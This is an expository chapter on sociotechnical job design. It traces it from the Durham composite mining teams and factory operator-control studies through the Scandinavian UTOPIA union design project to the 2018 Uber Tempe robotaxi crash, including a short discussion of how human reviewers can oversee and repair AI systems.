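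The conventional team's supervisors spent much of their time bargaining over a price list of 170 items, while the composite team's list had seven. The composite team's supervisors could give more time to safety and supplies, and the pit's manager said, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit." Several supervisors felt that their jobs had vanished, though, and one of three more senior posts did become unnecessary.

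### From the coal face to design principles

Albert Cherns, an associate of the institute, drew nine principles from this experience in 1976. Mumford lists them in *Socio-Technical Design* and describes their shared objective as joint optimisation of the social and technical systems. Several are easy to recognise in the composite team.

Under "minimal critical specification", designers specify only what is essential. Management needed a complete cycle every day, but it did not need to decide which man filled and which man pulled. Another principle is that when people cannot eliminate a deviation, they should control it as close as possible to where it starts. On the composite face, a shift that was running late could catch up by itself, while on the conventional face only management could deal with the delay. Information should go first to the people who have to act on it, but companies often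 send figures on a group's efficiency to its managers. Cherns also thought that a democratic workplace needs a democratic design process, and that design never finishes.

His principle of multifunctionality is the one most directly opposed to the component view. A team can protect itself against absence by having spare people, which Trist calls redundancy of parts, or by having spare skills, which he calls redundancy of functions. Suppose a conventional face has one spare man for each task. If two pullers are ill, the pulling is late even though a spare filler is idle. If most men could do most jobs, almost any spare man could take over. Redundancy of parts works well for components such as valves, which can't learn a second job, so engineers install a second valve.

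Chris Clegg, a psychologist who worked on one of the factory studies below, revised the principles for newer technology in *Sociotechnical Principles for System Design* (2000). His 19 principles still call for controlling problems at their source and giving people flexibility in how they do their tasks. They also cover how to divide tasks between people and machines, and call for managers and users to own the system and for someone to evaluate it afterwards. Such lists help designers notice what they have left out, but finding out how much a principle improves a particular workplace requires changing a job and measuring the result.

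### Faster repairs and fewer faults

Factories had divided up their work much as the mines had. Attewell, Huey and colleagues (1995) explain in *Emerging Technologies in Work Design* that followers of Taylor separated planning, maintenance and quality control from production. Some American manufacturers returned some of this work to production workers in the 1980s, when they were losing customers to better-made imports. Many assembly workers gained the authority to stop the line when they saw a defect, and some employers began paying workers to learn repair skills.

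Operators of computer-controlled machines usually run and monitor them, and call an engineer when something goes wrong. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, call this specialist control. They redesigned the jobs of people who ran computer-controlled assembly machines so that the operators dealt with most problems themselves, which they call operator control. After the change, the machines were out of action for less time, and the operators found the work more satisfying in itself and felt under less pressure.

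Downtime fell most on high-variance systems, where more unpredictable problems occur. The principle of controlling problems at their source would predict this, because who is allowed to restart a machine makes little difference if it rarely stops.

Operators could reduce downtime simply by being nearer than the engineer. Or they could learn why the machine stops and prevent it from stopping. Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992), in *Operator work design and robotics system performance*, were able to separate these explanations on a line of robots whose operators had begun to take more responsibility for managing faults. They had data for 101 shifts before the change and 127 shifts after it. Downtime is the product of two quantities:

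$$\text{downtime per shift} = \text{stops per shift} \times \text{average minutes per stop}.$$

A quicker response reduces the minutes per stop, and prevention reduces the number of stops. With invented figures for an eight-hour shift, the pattern would look like this:

| | Stops per shift | Minutes per stop | Downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators call an engineer | 12 | 10 | 120 minutes |
| Operators begin to deal with faults | 12 | 6 | 72 minutes |
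| Operators have learned to prevent some faults | 7 | 6 | 42 minutes |

On the real line, the robots' working time improved gradually after the change. The early gains came from shorter stops, and the later ones from preventing faults. Wall and his co-authors had predicted the early gains. The delay before the later ones suggests that the operators were learning. An operator who clears the same jam every morning may notice what happens just before it, which an engineer on a ten-minute visit would not see.

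The average length of a stop can be misleading by itself, because it depends on which faults people prevent. Suppose six of the 12 stops take two minutes each and the other six take ten. The total is 72 minutes and the average is six. If the operators learn to prevent all the short stops, downtime falls to 60 minutes but the average rises to ten, although nobody is repairing faults more slowly. A manager who judged the operators by their average repair time would conclude that they were getting worse.

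A study that follows one line before and after a change also can't rule out other causes. Engineers may have improved the robots during the same period, or the factory may have switched to parts that jam less. The 101 earlier shifts give a baseline, but only a similar line whose operators' jobs stayed the same could show what would have happened without the change.

### Was it the pay?

The most serious objection to these studies is that workers' pay often changed along with their responsibilities. On the robot line, operators took on fault management because of a new payment system. John Kelly argued in *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (1978) that pay incentives and harder work explained much of the improvement in the classic cases, including the coal mines.

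The composite miners had a strong incentive to produce, since up to 42 per cent of their possible earnings depended on output. They got no extra pay for fixing problems that other miners had left. A textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, where groups of workers took over groups of looms in the 1950s, also negotiated a new payment scheme before the first trials.

To separate the two effects, a researcher would want four teams, one for each combination of old or new job and old or new pay. The Durham comparison and the robot line each cover only two of these combinations, the old job with the old pay and the new job with the new pay.

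Trist and colleagues partly answer this, as they also compared two composite teams on adjacent panels (sections) of the same pit. The teams had the same machinery, seam conditions and pay agreement, and each shared its earnings equally. But the men on No. 1 Panel mostly kept to one task and one workplace, while those on No. 2 Panel rotated.

No. 2 Panel consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal than No. 1 Panel, or 20 to 30 tons a week. Its absence rate was 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent on No. 1 Panel and 12 per cent in the whole pit. When the work became much heavier in the last five months, single-day absences doubled on No. 1 Panel but hardly changed on No. 2. The men on No. 1 Panel tried to clear any backlog within their own shift. The men on No. 2 Panel had worked the other shifts too and knew what each could manage, and they cleared the backlog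 over two or three shifts.

Pay can't explain these differences, so the organisation of the work had some effect. But the effect on output is small compared with the gap between the conventional and composite teams, and there were again only two teams. The teams had also chosen their own ways of working, so men who coped better with change may have preferred rotation. It remains unclear how much of the larger gap came from shared pay.

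There is also some evidence that self-management can work without a bonus. Trist describes groups of 20 to 25 miners in the East Midlands who did every task on a single shift for the same daily wage. Their productivity was unusually high, but they were using a new kind of cutting machine, which may have been responsible. The regional union then negotiated special pay for the men who operated new equipment, and various classes of workers got bonuses. This broke up the groups, and the conventional system returned within a year or two.

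The timing is the best argument that pay alone does not explain the robot line's results. An incentive can make people hurry from the first day, but hurrying does not explain why faults became rarer later. The operators must have learned something, or someone else must have improved the line. Still, the operators may have learned it for the money. This objection applies less to the 1990 study because it began with a redesign of the job rather than a change in pay.

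Kelly's objection therefore seems right as a warning against giving autonomy all the credit, but pay is both a rival explanation and part of the design. The conventional miners made extra work for each other partly because their pay rewarded it. Under Cherns's principles, support systems such as pay should encourage the behaviour the design needs. A company that gives operators more responsibility but keeps paying them for something else has little reason to expect the results in these studies.

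### What the miners did not decide

The composite team does well on most of the four questions about treating people as components. The men had a whole task rather than what the machines left over. They could change the order of the work, put their most experienced men where the roof was bad, or leave less urgent jobs for later, so the design did not depend on a fixed response. They also decided how to organise themselves.

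But the men did not decide how much work there would be. As the coal on the two composite panels became thinner, managers had them cut deeper to keep up production, until each filler was moving 17.5 tons of coal and stone per shift. The bonus depended on the volume of coal, so the men earned nothing for the extra stone. A man who shifted ten tons to get eight tons of coal was in effect paid for 80 per cent of his effort, but if he had to shift 12 tons to get the same coal, he was paid for only two-thirds of it. Rotation spread this load more fairly but couldn't reduce it.

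The miners also had little influence on the machinery. Unions later tried to shape the technology itself, most famously in the Scandinavian UTOPIA project for newspaper workers.

Self-management did not spread far, which is puzzling if it really raised output by a fifth. The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results, but it was closing uneconomic pits and did not want to risk upsetting a delicate agreement with the union. In Ahmedabad, the leader of the textile workers' union told Trist that other mill owners did not want to share power. In an American mine in the 1970s, a self-managing section achieved good results, but some inexperienced recruits then got places on a second section at the top rate of pay. Other miners resented this so much that their union split.

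Trist partly attributes such failures to unconscious envy of the innovators, but this explanation is hard to test and seems unnecessary because managers had obvious reasons to protect their authority. Composite working also took a year to negotiate and required the men to have several skills. Mumford reports that many companies tried sociotechnical methods in the 1970s but few of the attempts lasted. Experience at Volvo's Kalmar car plant in Sweden showed that self-managing groups working in different places or at different times have more trouble coordinating than groups under a conventional hierarchy. They need excellent information systems, which miners did not need because they could see the state of the coal face.

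At the Ahmedabad mill, the sheds with automatic looms kept the group method and their high performance, while the sheds with ordinary looms slowly went back to the old ways as training lapsed and new managers arrived. We can't tell from one case whether automation was the reason, but the case counts against the idea that more automatic machinery makes self-management obsolete.

### Giving overseers something to repair

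People who oversee autonomous systems often work under specialist control. They may watch the system and report a problem, but someone else diagnoses and fixes it.

Suppose an AI system for approving invoices starts misreading one supplier's invoices because the supplier has changed their layout. The supplier sends 15 invoices a day. Under specialist control, the reviewer rejects each one and reports the problem to the developers, who fix it after 20 working days. By then the reviewer has dealt with the same error 300 times. Under operator control, the reviewer can see which part of the page the system is misreading, correct its instructions for that supplier and test the correction on last month's invoices. If this takes a day, the reviewer deals with only 15 errors.

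The reviewer also learns how the system tends to fail, and may recognise the next problem sooner. Diagnosing small faults gives reviewers practice, which partly answers Bainbridge's worry that monitors lose their skill. The assembly-machine operators' greater satisfaction suggests that this is also a better job than pressing "approve" and "reject" all day.

The factory results may not apply directly to reviewing loan applications, though. A robot operator who clears a jam can see whether the line starts again, but a reviewer who wrongly rejects an application may never find out. Without that feedback, the reviewer can't learn what the robot operators apparently learned. A company would have to supply it, for instance by following up a sample of rejected applications.

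Repairing software can also affect much more than repairing a machine. An operator who adjusts one robot badly spoils that robot's work, but a reviewer who changes a shared instruction may alter thousands of decisions that other people are responsible for. This is a reason to test changes, make them easy to reverse, and perhaps limit them to the reviewer's own cases. It doesn't justify keeping the reviewer from investigating why the system made a mistake, since investigating doesn't change the system.

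Repairing the system may even make someone worse at checking it. A reviewer who wrote the instruction for a supplier's invoices will probably overlook the same problems when checking them. Nuclear analysts try to avoid this sort of dependence. A different reviewer should therefore check the invoices that the instruction affects.

The principle of controlling problems at their source is also harder to apply. Cherns wanted the group that experiences a problem to solve it, close to where it starts. The composite miners could do this because the same team caused the delays and suffered from them. An error in an AI system may start in training that another company did a year earlier, while the reviewer experiences the consequences. Giving the reviewer more authority will not correct the training. The reviewer needs a way to make the developer respond, such as a contract that sets a deadline for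 repairs and lets the reviewer suspend the system until it is fixed.

AI systems can increasingly find and fix software faults by themselves. This could reduce downtime more than operator control did, and neither factory study compared operators with a machine that repairs itself. But overseers would lose practice on small faults. A company could preserve some of that practice by having overseers diagnose some faults before they see the system's explanation.

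Pay deserves the same attention as permissions. If a company pays its reviewers by the number of cases they clear and its complaints staff by the number of complaints they close, reviewers gain by approving doubtful cases quickly, and the complaints staff gain from the complaints that follow. Neither group has any reason to ask why the system keeps producing doubtful cases. The company has put them in the same position as the cuttermen and the fillers, and giving the reviewers access to the system's settings will not help much until it changes what it pays them for.

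## The UTOPIA project: newspaper workers as designers

The Durham miners decided who did which job, but they had to use the machinery the coal board gave them. In the 1970s some Scandinavian trade unions began to demand a say in the machinery too. They worked with computer scientists, first to bargain over the systems employers were introducing and later to design one of their own. Participatory design largely grew out of these projects, and Bannon wrote his 1989 essay in the same research community, at Aarhus University.

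### The metalworkers' data agreements

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research on the computer systems that factories used for planning and control. *The Trade Unions* (Kristen Nygaard and Terje Bergo, 1975) describes it as the first major research project in Norway that a union carried out without the employers. Nygaard was already well known for helping to develop SIMULA, the first object-oriented programming language (Kuhn and Winograd, *Participatory Design*, 1996).

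The first plan was conventional. Researchers would study two or three systems, survey the union's goals and draw up its demands, and local unions at four workplaces would comment. Ehn, who later led the UTOPIA project, writes in his history *Scandinavian Design* that the union members found they could not apply the results to their daily work. Managers had discussed planning methods for decades and knew what they wanted from a consultant's report, but the unions had no settled goals for computers.

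The project therefore reversed the roles, with local unions choosing the problems and researchers helping to investigate them. Groups of workers met at least twice a week for two or three hours. They started from problems that everyone at the workplace knew, and learned about computing as they needed it. One group evaluated a production information system that the company was still developing, and others proposed a new way of running an assembly line and drafted a policy programme for the local union.

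The best-known result was a series of "data agreements", beginning with a local one in 1974 and a national one in April 1975. Management had to tell the employees' representatives about planned computer systems, in language that non-specialists could understand, before putting its decisions into effect. The representatives also got access to all documentation, and many workplaces elected "data shop stewards" to deal with it. Course slides from the University of Oslo (2022) trace the participation rules in Norway's present Working Environment Act to these agreements.

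### The repair shop in Örebro

DEMOS, a Swedish project that began in 1975, showed that a seat on a committee can give workers little influence. The State Railways wanted to introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR at its locomotive repair shop in Örebro. Management set up project groups, each with at least one union representative. The groups interviewed the repair workers, split their jobs into small steps and combined these with a database of standard times from large companies. The computer then produced instructions such as "crawl into position" and "remove cotter pin", much as Taylor's managers had written out tasks.

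After two years the union asked the DEMOS researchers to check the timings. Together they concluded that the timings mattered much less than the prospect that the system would take the skill out of the work. This shift was fortunate, because if the union had only corrected the timings, it would have helped make ISA-KLAR more accurate.

Fourteen union members then ran their own investigation. They reported that people wasted a lot of time searching for tools and spare parts, a problem that more precise timing would not have solved. Union representatives kept asking management's project groups to deal with such problems first. But the groups went on discussing technical details and never put how to plan the work on the agenda.

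The union finally demanded a halt until the two sides had agreed on how to design and use the system. Management officially accepted this and appointed two planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician. In practice the repair workers did the design. They proposed that everyone learn every task, from dismantling to final installation, and that teams plan their own work, much as the composite miners had. Ehn quotes a 1988 report that found the union's later agreement on computer systems had made a real dialogue with management possible. But the shop also had a new managing director who already agreed with much of what the union wanted, so it is hard to say how much the agreement achieved by itself.

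### Wooden mice and a cardboard printer

A union could restrict or even stop a bad system, but the other systems on the market were often no better. Newspaper workers had particular reason to worry about this because computers were taking over page make-up, the job of arranging text, headlines and pictures on a page. In the United States and Britain, the whole occupation was in danger. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) describes how the Nordic unions moved from a "defensive" strategy of limiting the damage to an "offensive" one of developing technology themselves.

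UTOPIA ran from 1981 to the mid-1980s. Its name is a Scandinavian acronym for training, technology and products from a quality-of-work perspective. *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, lists the participants as five members of the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers from two universities and the Swedish Center for Working Life. The center and a government technology board provided most of the money.

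The two sides spent the first months learning about each other's work. Together they visited newspapers with older and newer equipment, research laboratories, suppliers and trade shows. The researchers also interviewed the graphic workers and turned the answers into diagrams of how information would flow through a future system. Ehn (1992) admits in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action* that this "was not very successful".

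His explanation draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who contrasted knowing the height of Mont Blanc with knowing how a clarinet sounds. Anyone who knows the height can state it, but no one can put the sound into words. Likewise, a typographer can explain that the body text goes on the page before the headline, but can only show how to handle the knife that cuts the text to fit, or what makes a page look balanced, by doing it or by pointing to good and bad examples.

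The researchers therefore built mock-ups that the typographers could work with, including wooden mice, paper menus and a laser printer made from a cardboard box. Colour slides, which they also pasted on the walls, showed what would appear on the screen at each step. A typographer could sit at this pretend workstation, make up a page and find out where the design made the work harder. The group also had a real graphics workstation for demonstrating prototypes. Some members of the Swedish union's board doubted the project until Ehn brought a bag of the wooden mice to a meeting in 1982 and passed them round.

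The participants designed the organisation of work as well as the software. They used a box of waxed cards to model how a newspaper divided up its work and to try out other arrangements. In 1983 the project published specifications of what graphic workers should require from new technology and from the organisation of work around it. Unions used these in local negotiations, so the specifications could be useful even at a newspaper that bought a different system. All of the union's roughly 50,000 members received the final 48-page issue of the project's newsletter.

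### A screen for two pages

While working at the mock-up, one typographer said the screen should be bigger so that it could show two facing pages at once.

Someone analysing the typographer's limits would have asked how small the letters could be before people misread them, how many commands a person could remember, and how long they could look at a screen without tiring. A system that showed one page at a time, in large type and with a short menu, might have passed every test. But readers see two pages at once when they open a newspaper, so the person who lays them out presumably has to judge them together. The requirement to show both pages came from knowing what makes a good newspaper page rather than from any human limit.

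A careful interviewer might have discovered this without a cardboard mock-up. The mock-up was probably more useful for tasks like cropping a picture, which the typographer could demonstrate while explaining it. It also let the designers contribute what they knew, for instance that very large, sharp displays were extremely expensive at the time. Ehn records the request for a bigger screen but not whether any newspaper got one.

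### What became of the system

The state-owned supplier Liber was already developing a text and image system called TIPS, and the UTOPIA group wrote requirements for it. The newspaper Aftonbladet in Stockholm used a pilot version of the image system in real production, and several other newspapers tested TIPS. But Liber ran short of capital before finishing the product and sold the rights to a company mainly interested in image processing. Bødker and colleagues regard the methods and what the participants learned as more important results than the pilot system.

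Ehn blamed the commercial failure on small countries' lack of money and technical expertise. He was more worried about the unions. Once page make-up moved to a screen, either graphic workers or journalists could do it, and each group had reason to claim it. Ehn thought some solutions would harm neither group, but that the unions' failure to cooperate might defeat the project even if the newspaper owners did not. The five union members in the project were all graphic workers. If journalists had also sat at the mock-up, the conflict might have come out earlier, and the requirements might have been different.

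Ehn also reported that most users in these projects found design work boring, and that some stopped taking part. He adopted three conditions from the management theorist Russell Ackoff: participation has to make a difference, somebody has to be likely to carry out the results, and it has to be fun. His later projects used role play and games to make participation fun. TIPS failed the second condition, which games can do little to meet.

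Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that far more graphic workers had kept their occupation in Sweden than in Britain or the United States. UTOPIA may have helped, but strong unions could have protected these jobs even without taking part in design.

In 2000, Bødker and colleagues found it ironic that work had hardly become more rewarding in the early 1980s, when the unions were strongest. It improved later, in the direction the unions had wanted, when the unions were weaker and top managers had decided that skilled, involved workers were good for productivity. Workers can evidently get better jobs without winning a dispute over them, but the improvement then depends on managers continuing to believe that it pays.

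### Who decides in ETHICS

Enid Mumford, the British social scientist cited in the discussion of the coal mines, developed a participatory design method that management initiates, called ETHICS (Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems). Howard and Schneider's *Worker Participation in Technological Change* describes the version she developed with the Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer. When a company plans to automate a department, it forms a design group of workers from many different jobs. The group analyses its own workplace, proposes other ways of organising the tasks and helps choose technology to suit them. Technical experts advise the group, and a management steering committee sets the limits of its work.

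| Decision | ETHICS | UTOPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the project | Management | The graphic workers' union and the researchers |
| Setting the limits of the design | Management's steering committee | The union and the researchers, within their budget |
| Organising the work | The design group makes proposals | Graphic workers and researchers make proposals |
| Choosing the technology | The design group helps to choose it | Graphic workers help to write requirements for a new system |
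| Putting the result into use | Management | The supplier and the newspaper owners, who may have to negotiate with local unions |

Suppose a company with 12 clerks wants to automate its office, and the steering committee has already decided to keep eight. The design group can decide whether each of the eight should handle whole cases or only one step, which will make a large difference to their working day. But it can't question whether four people need to go. Howard and Schneider object that methods like ETHICS treat users as people who perform certain functions and not as people with interests of their own. They prefer negotiation, in which the number of jobs would also be open to discussion.

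This criticism seems fair, but ETHICS has a practical advantage. The managers who set the limits can also implement the result, so the eight clerks will probably get the jobs they designed. UTOPIA's participants could ask for almost anything, but nobody had to build or buy it. At Örebro, the union did its own investigation and then bargained with an employer who had a decision to make. An approach like this combines some of the advantages of both.

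### Could it work elsewhere?

The usual objection to the Scandinavian projects is that few other countries have such strong unions and favourable laws. Lundin thinks UTOPIA would probably not have happened without the government agencies, the state-owned supplier and the sympathetic newspapers. Ehn himself wrote that ordinary companies did not provide the conditions for such a design process.

Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977 made employers negotiate before any major change. The prime minister, Olof Palme, called it the greatest reform since universal suffrage, but many union members were disappointed that employers could still decide alone if negotiations failed. The repair workers in Örebro had begun their investigation before the act came into force, and they relied on being well organised and on researchers' help at least as much as on the law.

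The methods have spread well beyond Scandinavia. Bødker and colleagues write that most developers now give "at least lip service" to involving users early and trying out prototypes. But a company that uses mock-ups like the cardboard printer without giving the union a right to negotiate is doing something closer to ETHICS.

Unions have also influenced technology where they have no members. TCO, a Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, created a certificate for computers and display screens. By 2000 more than 100 million people worldwide were using certified equipment, most without knowing that a union was behind the label. Certification works because manufacturers want to sell to buyers who ask for it. It is better suited to things a laboratory can test, such as screens, than to how an office divides up its work.

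UTOPIA was also very small, and five people can't represent 50,000 in the way a survey can. One typographer is enough to point out that a screen is too narrow, but the size of the group matters a great deal when users want different things, as the graphic workers and journalists did. A few skilled volunteers have no authority to settle such differences for everyone else, which is a reason to have elected representatives as well as expert users.

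More worryingly, participation may only ratify what managers have already decided. This nearly happened in Örebro, where the union had representatives in the project groups from the beginning. Ehn concluded that participation is not enough unless the union builds its own knowledge in parallel. The Örebro union later demanded the right to negotiate a project's directives before the project started. It also demanded resources for its own investigation, which the employer would count as part of the cost of the new system. Whether an employer has met these demands is easy to check, which makes them a better test of participation than the number of meetings workers attend.

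Bødker, in *Computer applications as mediators of design and use*, agrees with Bannon that users should try a new technology in some form before judging it. This is their answer to people who doubt that users can say anything useful about technology they have never seen. In 1982 the typographers had never heard of a desktop laser printer until the designers proposed one. The cardboard version reminded them of the proof machines they had used with lead type, and they could judge its value and discuss where it should fit into their work.

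That reply works best for tools that improve an existing craft. Ehn concedes that relying on traditional skills may get in the way of really revolutionary designs, and that it isn't obvious which users should take part in designing them. Desktop publishing soon let people without training in typography lay out pages. Typographers could hardly have judged neutrally whether that was a good idea, though they would have known better than anyone what the new pages lacked.

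UTOPIA does better than the earlier cases on the four questions about treating people as components. It described typographers by what they could do, aimed to preserve a whole craft, and gave some of them a large part in the design. It also did not depend on a fixed response from them, because the researchers wanted the computer to be a tool that a skilled person controls, like the typographer's knife. The idea of the computer as a tool is the hardest to transfer to autonomous systems, because such a system does the work itself and its designers have to decide what is left for the person to be skilled at.

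### Journalists and dockworkers in 2025

Recent disputes over AI and automation have mostly been about whether and how employers may use a system, rather than its design. One was at Politico, an American political news organisation. Its union contract requires 60 days' notice and an opportunity to bargain before the company introduces AI that substantially affects the journalists' work. It also requires human oversight when the company uses AI to gather news. Politico published AI-written live summaries of political events in 2024, and later gave paying subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. The union took both to arbitration, and in late 2025 the arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract.

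The journalists could therefore enforce their right to be told, to bargain and to have a person oversee the output. But the company had already decided what the two products were for and released them, and the ruling came more than a year after the first summaries appeared. This case is much closer to the Norwegian data agreements than to UTOPIA. A right to human oversight also creates a new task for somebody, and the contract may be satisfied even if that person has too little time to do it well.

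Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025, after a strike the previous autumn in which automation was a main issue. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment but allows semi-automated equipment, with protections for dockworkers' jobs. The union had enough power to settle how far automation could go, but it did not design the cranes, and a guarantee of jobs does not determine what those jobs will be like. A dockworker may keep a job but spend it watching a nearly automatic crane that hardly ever fails, which is the role Fitts and colleagues warned against in 1951.

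To bargain over the content of such a job, workers would have to try it before the employer orders the equipment. Cardboard mockups are less useful for this than they were in 1982. An empty box could stand in for the laser printer because everyone knew what the printer would do, but a paper model of an AI system can't show which mistakes the system will make or how convincing they will look. Workers would need to use the real system on old cases whose correct answers they already know. An employer can usually arrange that in a few days during a trial period, before it commits to buying.

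## The 2018 Tempe crash and today's robotaxis: people as the backup

Companies that test driverless cars employ safety drivers, whose job is much like watching a nearly automatic crane. They sit behind the wheel while software drives, and take over if it makes a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down towards her phone.

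### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's own driving system, travelling at about 44 mph on a street with working streetlights. Herzberg was crossing nearly 400 feet from the nearest crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and video of the driver.

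| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
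| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, now too close to steer round, and starts a one-second delay | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
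| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not work out where she was going. It needed at least two positions to calculate an object's direction. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and started again from one, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. The design did not account for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk.

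Uber's safety drivers could have told the engineers that leaving such pedestrians out of the software was a mistake, because the drivers routinely met them. The company had even trained its drivers for these encounters, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, the system would check whether the hazard was real, or the driver would take over, although the car did not alert the driver that the delay had begun. Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. But even after the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not if it would just make the impact less severe.

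The delay probably mattered less than the late recognition. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 73 feet away when the delay began. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking force could build up, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. The hardest braking the car was physically capable of might almost have stopped it in time.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off while Uber's software was driving and relied on a person as the backup instead. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and there was no way to prioritize conflicting commands to the brakes. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably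 somewhat optimistic.

### An 11-mile loop

Vasquez was driving round an 11.2-mile loop that she had completed 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. She had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving a day and four and a half hours without a break.

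Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. A tablet then made the notes simpler, so Uber gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have seen Herzberg, and Vasquez would have found it harder to watch television beside a colleague. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) says Vasquez liked working nights and working alone.

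The inward-facing camera could have replaced some of this supervision, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. She had never received a reprimand, and in late 2017 Uber gave her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

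### What vigilance research predicts

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment on why radar operators miss signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and had to report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

People also monitor a machine less carefully if it has been dependable. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people a simulated flying task while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. The NTSB cites this experiment among its evidence for "automation complacency", which means paying too little attention to an automatic system because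 it seldom fails. Improving the software can therefore make the safety driver worse at catching the errors that remain.

Vasquez's case doesn't fit this research exactly, because Mackworth's volunteers missed signals while looking at the dial, whereas she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Records show her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds, long enough for the car to travel about a third of a mile at 45 mph.

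The research explains why safety drivers become inattentive, but it doesn't show that she had to watch television. It does suggest that a company should expect some drivers to look for something else to do, and the 18 drivers Uber had caught were direct evidence of this.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This seems likely, but supervising a car is different from driving it. An ordinary driver brakes on seeing someone in the road. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so they had to wait and see whether the software would respond, which used up some of those seconds.

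Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo studied this problem in 2018. They had 76 people supervise a very reliable self-driving car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid an obstacle. 21 of them hit the obstacle even though they could see it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. Making sure that a driver looks at the road is therefore necessary but not enough to prevent a crash.

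### Who took the blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, after taking methamphetamine. Uber had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. According to Streetsblog USA, the company acknowledged underestimating how hard the drivers' job would be.

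The criminal case was much narrower. The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so the file went to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the attorney gave no further reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

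Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this pattern a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest person absorbs the blame when an automated system over which they had limited control fails, and this protects the system's reputation. Elish's other examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An earlier Slate article on the idea, *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), warned that the human "may become simply a component" that bears the responsibility. This version of the component view is unusual because the designers need the person to be blameable as well as to perform a task.

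There is still a good case for holding Vasquez responsible. Police called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019). Uber had trained her for at least three weeks and forbidden her to use a phone while driving. She faced none of the conflicting alarms that confused the 737 MAX pilots and could have taken control at any moment by touching the brake, so "limited control" describes them better than her. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's records contradicted this.

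But Vasquez's responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that safety advocates objected to charging only the person behind the wheel, which is more convincing than arguing that she did nothing wrong. Uber had 254 safety drivers in Tempe, so it had to consider how often some of them would behave badly, while a prosecutor has to consider whether one driver did. If Uber had dismissed Vasquez a week earlier, someone else would have been doing the same job alone, with the same software and hardly any supervision.

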